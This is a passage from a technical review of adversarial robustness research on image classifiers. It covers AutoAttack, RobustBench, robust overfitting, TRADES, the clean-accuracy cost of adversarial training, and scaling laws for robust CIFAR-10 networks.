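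The original evaluation had contained a warning. Examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, although the direct attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs that gradients may be misleading an attack:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network succeeds more often than one with access.
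- An attack with no limit on the change fails to fool the network every time.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Mądry and colleagues' evaluation had included all of these checks. Passing them is not conclusive because, as Athalye and colleagues note, the list may not cover every case.

### AutoAttack

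Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and researchers testing their own defences may do it badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein started from two weaknesses in ordinary PGD.

One weakness of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which the tester has to guess. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

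The other weakness is the loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 does not change any of its answers, but it can make the computed gradient zero. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 2. The wrong label then has a probability of about 0.12, and the gradient is proportional to this probability. If the lead becomes 200, the probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

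Croce and Hein's alternative loss is

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the best score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first two run the improved PGD, once with the usual loss and once with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the network's scores, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

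The variety of attacks mattered. One CIFAR-10 network in the test looked almost perfectly robust because its accuracy fell only from 81.3% on clean inputs to 79.7% against the improved PGD with the usual loss. The full set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.2%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. For 13 networks, the drop was more than ten percentage points. Robust accuracy fell much less for networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The most robust defences in the comparison were mostly variations on this method.

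The MNIST result counts slightly against the conjecture that PGD is as strong as any gradient-based attack needs to be. Random search reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based attack in the set reduced it only to 90.57%. Even this network had mildly misleading gradients, judging by the signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public ranking. The maintainers test every submitted network themselves, using the same budgets. To keep the results comparable, they exclude classifiers that have zero gradients almost everywhere, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. Similar designs had misled earlier tests.

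The leaderboard also accepts results from other attacks and shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. This matters because a fixed test encourages designers to build defences that happen to pass it. For the three best CIFAR-10 entries at the time of the paper, additional attacks lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack by at most 0.06 percentage points.

AutoAttack does not always give the lowest robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein, who developed it, presented it as a minimum test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It also reports that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, can mask gradients under some training settings.

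Another criticism is that the test is unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors can spot nearly all of AutoAttack's images at the standard budget of 8/255, and that the attack becomes less effective at higher image resolutions. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, so the first finding is weak evidence that detectors would catch an attacker who tries to evade them.

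No set of attacks can prove that a network is robust, and checking every permitted change exactly is computationally intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. The alternative is to prove that at least a certain share of inputs is safe, but this often greatly underestimates the true share unless the network was trained to make such proofs easier.

A proof and an attack can together narrow the range in which a network's robust accuracy must lie. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value must lie between those figures. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the 44.04% from AutoAttack is only an upper limit.

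### Robust overfitting

PGD training can make a model less robust if it runs for too long. In ordinary deep learning, practitioners often train for as long as they can, because this rarely reduces accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, accuracy on altered test images gets worse after a certain point, even as the loss on altered training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting.

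In their repetition of the CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. By the end of training it was 48.6%. The same decline appeared on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
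| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The training attack still works here, unlike in the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, but what the network learns from the altered training images no longer carries over to new ones.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training where it was most robust. Choosing that point using the test images would inflate the measured accuracy, so Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used those instead. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the point that scored highest on the test images.

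Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, apparently a large improvement over PGD training, but that figure came from a network saved early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and test attack.

Rice and colleagues also tried other standard remedies for overfitting: penalising large weights, masking out patches of the images and blending pairs of images together. None of these, used alone to the end of training, matched early stopping. Making the network larger improved robust accuracy but did not close the gap between the best and final results. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier gave a clear gain, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

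Rice and colleagues showed that neither classical statistics nor the modern theory of large networks fully explained the effect. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace it to training images that are difficult to classify even before an attack. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training, then tracked accuracy on the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, accuracy on the hard images began to rise as robust accuracy on test images began to drop. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed. The drop in robust accuracy was steeper with larger budgets.

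A simple classifier shows why an attack affects hard images more. Suppose the correct label's score is 1 for a hard image and 4 for an easy one, and the logistic function converts these scores into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.98. An attack that lowers each score by 1 reduces the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.95, a drop of 0.23 for the hard image but only 0.03 for the easy one. The hard image therefore influences the weight updates much more than before, and Lee and colleagues argue that the network can fit it only by memorising its label.

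To test whether the hard images caused the decline, the researchers removed them partway through adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images improved, and the gain was larger than the gain in clean accuracy when they removed hard images during ordinary training. However, this method requires a cut-off between hard and easy images, and they found no practical way to choose the best one.

Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image but soften the labels. Their method trains the network to give the correct label a probability below 1, with lower targets for harder images. This reduces the pressure to memorise hard images while still letting the network learn from them. They report gains in robustness across several datasets and training methods. Their theorem on how attacks magnify difficulty covers only a linear classifier, so the explanation for deep networks rests on these experiments.

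## Lost accuracy and attacks not seen in training

A network trained on altered images usually makes more mistakes on unaltered ones. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. Papers on new defences tend to compare them with earlier defences rather than with ordinary networks, so the loss is easy to overlook. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks.

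### The size of the loss

Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each defended model. The result depends on the ordinary model chosen, so the table gives the average loss in percentage points against three references: a model with the same or a similar architecture, a model with exactly the same architecture, and the best ordinary model published for the dataset.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only | Best ordinary model |
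|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |

A loss of 7.59 points in accuracy nearly triples the number of images misclassified. Undefended CIFAR-10 models typically reach 96% accuracy, so they misclassify 4 images in 100, while their defended versions misclassify almost 12.

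The gaps to the best ordinary model are wider because they include differences unrelated to adversarial training. Robustness researchers mostly use WideResNets, an older family of networks, while the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5% accuracy. About 7.6 points of the 12-point gap on CIFAR-10 therefore come from adversarial training, and the other 4.4 come from the weaker architecture. The 7.6 points are the better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but the full 12 points matter to a company choosing a model for a product, because it doesn't have to use a WideResNet.

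These figures come from a single-author preprint by Bunzel, who took the ordinary accuracies from earlier publications instead of training the models under equal conditions. For 94 of the 184 models with an architecture match, no published figure existed for the exact architecture, so he used the figure for a related one. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but their ordinary accuracies come from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

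The 17.47-point loss for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated loss of 20.21 points, which implies an accuracy of 95.34% with ordinary training. Bunzel gives that same figure for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A similar WideResNet reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average of 13.96 points from exact matches is safer, although it is based on only ten models.

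Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are much more consistent with one another, and their main result is hard to dismiss. Only a few defended models matched or beat their ordinary counterparts, and none beat them by more than 0.4 points.

### A case where the loss is unavoidable

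Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy may be inherent in the data, so that no training method could avoid it. Their proof uses an artificial classification task with one reliable feature and many weak ones.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

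An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, can shift each weak feature against the label and move its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always close to +1 or −1, so the attack cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

A cleverer classifier cannot combine the two advantages. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

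δ·p/(1 − p),

which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 arises because the attack makes inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable. If an input with label +1 has a correct first feature, the attack makes its weak features point to −1, so it becomes statistically identical to a clean input with label −1 whose first feature is wrong. The classifier must treat the two alike, so a prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other. Inputs with a correct first feature are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can err on at most a fifth of the rare clean inputs, so after an attack it can be right on at most a fifth of the common ones.

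More training data would not help here, because the limit follows from the task itself. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler case. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can change an input by up to ε can always move it into the next stripe. A classifier that labels every input positive is right for half of them, and no attack can change its output.

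Only experiments can show whether photographs resemble these examples. Tsipras and colleagues found some support for the resemblance in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. When they trained it only on the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, it was fairly robust without adversarial training. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

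### Limited data as another explanation

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real images, unlike the stripes, leave room between classes. In four image datasets, pictures with different labels are far enough apart that the regions an attacker can reach from them do not overlap. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on those pictures.

That rules out the stripes as a model of these datasets, but it does not show that training can find such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that even where a perfect classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from weak features, and adversarial training would still lower that accuracy by taking those features away.

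If a good classifier exists, adversarial training must miss it for some other reason, possibly a shortage of data. A small linear example shows how extra examples with correct labels can do harm.

1. The true rule multiplies three features by the weights (1, 0, 1) and adds the results. The training set contains one clean input, (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1.
2. Many weights fit this input. Like many learning methods, this one picks the smallest that do, (0, 0, 1).
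3. Adversarial training adds an altered input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1), which give the irrelevant second feature half the credit that belongs to the first.
4. Suppose that the features vary independently around zero in new clean inputs, with a variance of 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The mean squared error then rises from 1 to 2.5.

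With more clean data, the method would learn the true weights and the altered input would do no harm. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports this pattern in a curve-fitting problem, where adversarial training increased the error on clean inputs, but by less as the training set grew.

The missing data can be unlabelled. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and the robust model then trains on those as well. In the example, this favours weights that agree with the ordinary model on typical inputs while still fitting the altered input. The best such weights are (0.9, 0.1, 1), with an error of 0.1. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression of this kind. On CIFAR-10, self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy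 compared with adversarial training alone. This improvement does not show that self-training recovers the full accuracy of an ordinary network, which is a harder test.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for larger datasets. If a shortage of data causes the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite on real images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when the network had the whole training set. This suggests that a shortage of data is not the full explanation, although they tested only up to the size of the existing datasets, and the trend might reverse with more data.

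Judging by Bunzel's figures, at least some of the loss seems to have been avoidable. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published defended models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, and the gap between that average and the year's best ordinary model fell from 25 percentage points to under 14. Newer architectures account for part of the improvement.

### TRADES and the choice of balance

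Defenders can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness, whatever causes the trade-off. The loss function of Mądry and colleagues doesn't let them set this balance directly, because it measures only the loss on the worst alteration of each input. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to let them do so.

They start by splitting the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that the network classifies correctly but for which an altered version within the budget gets a different label.

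A network cannot train on these shares directly, because they change only in jumps. TRADES replaces each with a smooth quantity:

J(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) and p(x′) are the network's label probabilities for the clean and altered images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all labels, where p and q are a label's probabilities for the clean and altered images, and it is zero when the two sets agree.

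Suppose there are two labels and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The clean loss is 0.105, and the divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. The total loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6, so a larger β gives the change in the prediction more weight relative to the clean loss.

The search for x′ is a form of PGD that follows the gradient of the divergence instead of the loss. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so a search that started there would have no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the image first.

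The second term only requires the network to give the same answer before and after the attack, even if that answer is wrong. Because the term does not use the correct label, it allows training on unlabelled images, but a network could also make it zero by giving every image the same probabilities. The first term prevents this unless β is very large.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested each version against 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031.

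| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of robust accuracy gained takes away more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point and loses 2. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is so easy.

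With a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 increased the natural error from 11.4% to 15.1% but cut the boundary error from 39.5% to 28.3%, so robust accuracy rose from 49.1% to 56.6%. Rice and colleagues later attributed the 56.6% figure partly to early stopping. TRADES also won a 2018 contest with about 2,000 entries, in which rival teams attacked the networks without seeing their parameters.

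Zhang and colleagues proved that the two terms of TRADES bound the robust error when there are two labels, and extended the method to more labels by analogy. Talluri notes that gradient masking in TRADES depends on the batch size, the learning rate and β itself, so part of the difference in the PGD figures between two values of β could be an artefact of the test.

### Recent attempts to narrow the gap

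Many newer methods claim to improve the trade-off itself rather than move to a different point on it. One group of these methods is based on the view that adversarial training handles difficult images badly. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that an attack changed a trained network's raw scores less for images on which the defence failed than for those on which it held. They concluded that training already makes the network too insensitive to changes in the images on which it fails, while the boundary between labels remains too close to those images.

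*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can cause it to misclassify with alterations a tenth of the usual maximum size. Weakening the training attack on these fragile images hardly affected robustness and could improve accuracy on unaltered images. Weakening it on the remaining images made the network much less robust. The paper's method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller alterations for the fragile images. It also makes two randomly modified copies of each image (cropped differently, for example), attacks both and blends the results. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blend combines its predictions for the two unattacked copies in the same proportions.

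Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, divide training between two copies of the network. One copy trains on clean images and the other on altered ones, each with its own learning rate. A third network keeps a running average of their weights. Late in training, both copies periodically restart from this average. The defender uses the third network once training ends.

The table compares both methods with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The baseline was trained separately for each paper, so each method should be compared with the row above it.

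| Paper | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Alignment* | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| *Robust Alignment* | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| *Generalist++* | PGD | 84.32% | 44.37% |
| *Generalist++* | Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 89.09% | 46.07% |

Neither paper's main results include an ordinarily trained network, but Bunzel reports 93.02% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. Compared with that, RAAT recovers less than one of the ten points of clean accuracy that PGD training loses. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, RAAT's clean accuracy is 87.54% and PGD training's is 87.49%, so RAAT barely reduces the gap of about 8.5 points to ordinary training.

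Generalist recovers more than half of the lost accuracy and improves robustness. Some of its advantage may come from averaging weights, which plain PGD training does not do. *Robust Alignment* reports 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy for a PGD-trained network with averaged weights and a nearly identical architecture. Generalist is 5.6 points more accurate than that network on clean images but 3.8 points less accurate under attack, so it may mostly be trading robustness for clean accuracy.

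### Other distances

A network trained against changes limited by one distance measure is not guaranteed to be robust to changes limited by another. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by that amount, for an ℓ2 size of up to 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, far above an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. Each budget therefore allows some images that the other excludes.

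Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied what happens when one network must resist several kinds of alteration. One of the simplest remedies is to attack each training image under every distance and average the losses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) instead builds a single attack that computes the best move under each distance at every step and takes the one that raises the loss most. The same paper notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting some of their attacks from other points, so their robust accuracies might fall under a more thorough search.

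*Generalist++* compares these methods on CIFAR-10 using WideResNet-32-10 and AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 (about 0.5) for ℓ2. It also tests its own approach with one copy of the network for each distance, and with a third copy for clean images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ only | 87.32% | 46.11% | 53.97% |
| Average loss over both distances | 87.55% | 45.62% | 63.01% |
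| Single attack over both distances | 86.27% | 46.65% | 67.12% |
| Generalist, both distances | 88.10% | 53.29% | 68.07% |
| Generalist, both distances and clean | 89.66% | 50.62% | 63.44% |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ examples loses 33 points of accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. Training on both distances recovers 9 to 14 of those points and, in this experiment, barely reduces accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-100, where averaging the losses raised ℓ2 accuracy from 31.50% to 35.42% but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 25.64% to 22.19%.

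On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with Generalist for both distances reached 35.86% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 58.98% against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 34.96% and 57.30% for standard adversarial training. These gains of 0.90 and 1.68 points were much smaller than the gains on small images.

An attacker who can use either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 distance will pick whichever works on each image. Robustness to this attacker is measured by union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if both attacks fail. *Generalist++* reports a "union" accuracy of 60.68% for its best CIFAR-10 network, but this is the average of the two separate accuracies. The true union accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two, 53.29%, and is lower still if some images resist the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ2 attack.

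Wider tests suggest a large gap between average and worst-case results. Talluri measured it at 23.5 points on leading CIFAR-10 models. He also describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This result depends heavily on the strengths allowed, because a strong enough attack defeats any classifier. It does not mean that these models fail at the strengths they were trained for.

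### Unforeseen changes and unfamiliar inputs

Including more distance measures in training helps only against changes that the defender has thought of. Slightly rotating or smoothly warping a picture leaves its content intact but moves its edges, so many pixel values change by much more than 8/255, and the result falls outside the budgets used in adversarial training.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of ImageNet attacks to measure how well defences work against attacks not seen in training. The set included four new attacks that no defence could have trained on. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to the unforeseen attacks, and that testing with ℓ∞ attacks alone was too narrow a measure of robustness. They proposed a stricter standard than the usual one, requiring a defence to work against attacks its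 designers had not seen.

An adversarially trained network can also fail against changes within the size limit used in training if the starting image is unusual. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) reports that adversarial training protects an input less the further it is from the training data. To exploit this, an attacker first changes the image's contrast and brightness, by multiplying all pixel values by one constant and adding another, and then makes a small adversarial change. The attack had high success rates on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

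The brightness thresholds in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network suggest how this could happen. If the attacker first lightens a black background to 0.15, the usual budget of 0.3 can raise it to 0.45, which may be enough to pass the threshold. The digit is still easy to read, but a defence fitted to pure black and white no longer applies.

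## More data and compute on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' wide network correctly classified about 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. By 2024, the best networks classified about 75% correctly, even though the attacks were stronger. These networks still used multi-step adversarial training, but they were larger and trained on thousands of times as many images. If scale alone produced the gain, further scaling might eliminate the remaining errors.

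### Why robust learning needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave a theoretical reason why robust training needs more data. According to the summary in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), robust classification in a simple statistical model needs many more examples than ordinary classification, and the number grows with √d, where d is the number of input values.

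A small example shows why more data is needed. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 input values equals the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights. The ideal weights are all 1, and with n training examples each learned weight is typically off by 5/√n.

These errors mostly cancel on a clean input, so a single training example gives over 99.9% accuracy. An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can make the errors add up by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. Robust accuracy is close to zero after one example, about 30% after four and over 99% after ten. The errors stop mattering once 5/√n falls to about the size of the true weights, which takes a number of examples proportional to the square of the noise. If the noise grows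 with the fourth root of d, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with √d.

Robust networks are less accurate on new images than on their training images, and the gap can be much wider under attack. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) ran one of AutoAttack's attacks on a leading CIFAR-10 network. The network correctly classified 93.4% of attacked training images but only 73.9% of attacked test images. On clean images the gap was 6 points.

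### Unlabelled and generated images

The earliest large gains came from real photographs without labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) added them to the training data through self-training. Later work replaced the photographs with images from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used 100 million generated images, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used up to 50 million from a better diffusion model.

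The table shows results at a budget of 8/255. The 2019 row comes from a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, and the 2021 row comes from Talluri. The other rows come from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). The numbers after "WRN" (WideResNet) are the network's depth and width.

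| Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| Unlabelled photographs (2019) | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 1 million generated (2023) | WRN-28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million generated (2023) | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

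Increasing the number of images from 1 million to 20 million added over three points with the same network, but the 20-million-image run also trained for three times as many epochs. The 2023 recipe beat the 2021 one by 4.6 points with the same architecture, even though it used half as many images.

It is surprising that generated images help, because the 2023 generator was trained only on CIFAR-10 and so added no new photographs. They probably help partly because the network rarely sees the same image twice and so has little chance to memorise it. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may matter less than most researchers assume, and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. That evidence would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that hard images drive robust overfitting.

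### The scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this approach could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came in seven levels of quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a perfect generator would have an FID of 0.

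Their main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images for a network with N parameters and D training images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

- A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size. The fit gave A = 6.69 and α = 0.24, so doubling the parameters cuts this term by 15%.
- B′/D^β is the loss due to the limited number of images. With β = 0.23, doubling the dataset also cuts it by 15%.
- E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset.

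Image quality affects the last two terms:

B′ = 9.89·(1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16.

Worse images therefore raise the floor and shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove.

For the largest network, the largest dataset and the best generator, the three terms are 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561, which add up to 0.731. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, which gives 71%. This is accuracy against 40-step PGD, usually about a point higher than against AutoAttack. The floor accounts for most of the loss, so the quality of the images largely sets the limit:

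| FID of the training images | Floor E′ | Highest accuracy the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 14.26 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 90% |

The scaling laws implied that the 2023 record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it and had been trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.59% accuracy against AutoAttack, about a percentage point higher. Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. It reached 73.71% against AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

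They estimate that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The fitted constants imply a network with about 3 trillion parameters, trained on 45 trillion images.

### How firm is the plateau?

The largest run behind the main fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates the curve to four billion times as much compute. No generator has an FID of 0, and the straight line from loss to accuracy is based on networks with accuracy well below 90%.

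The choice of formula matters even more. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three approaches and describe the results as similar, but they differ on the point at issue. For images with an FID of 1.76 and a budget of 10²⁵ operations, roughly what a very large language model takes to train, the predictions are:

| Approach | Predicted loss | Floor | Accuracy implied by the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
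| Power law through the best runs | 0.50 | None | 88% |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Formula in which poor images cause earlier overfitting | 0.63 | 0.55 | 79% |

The simple power law has no floor, and by 10²⁵ operations its prediction is below the floors of both other formulas. It is probably too optimistic, since few trends continue unchanged over so many orders of magnitude. But it fits the same kind of training runs, so the predicted plateau is partly a result of choosing a formula with a floor. The third formula puts the floor for perfect images at 0.52, which lowers the plateau to about 87%.

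The scaling laws describe one recipe and one family of networks on one dataset. A better training method could change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and architectures. Their evidence that scaling this recipe improves robustness slowly is much stronger than their evidence for a ceiling at 90%.

### What people see in the altered images

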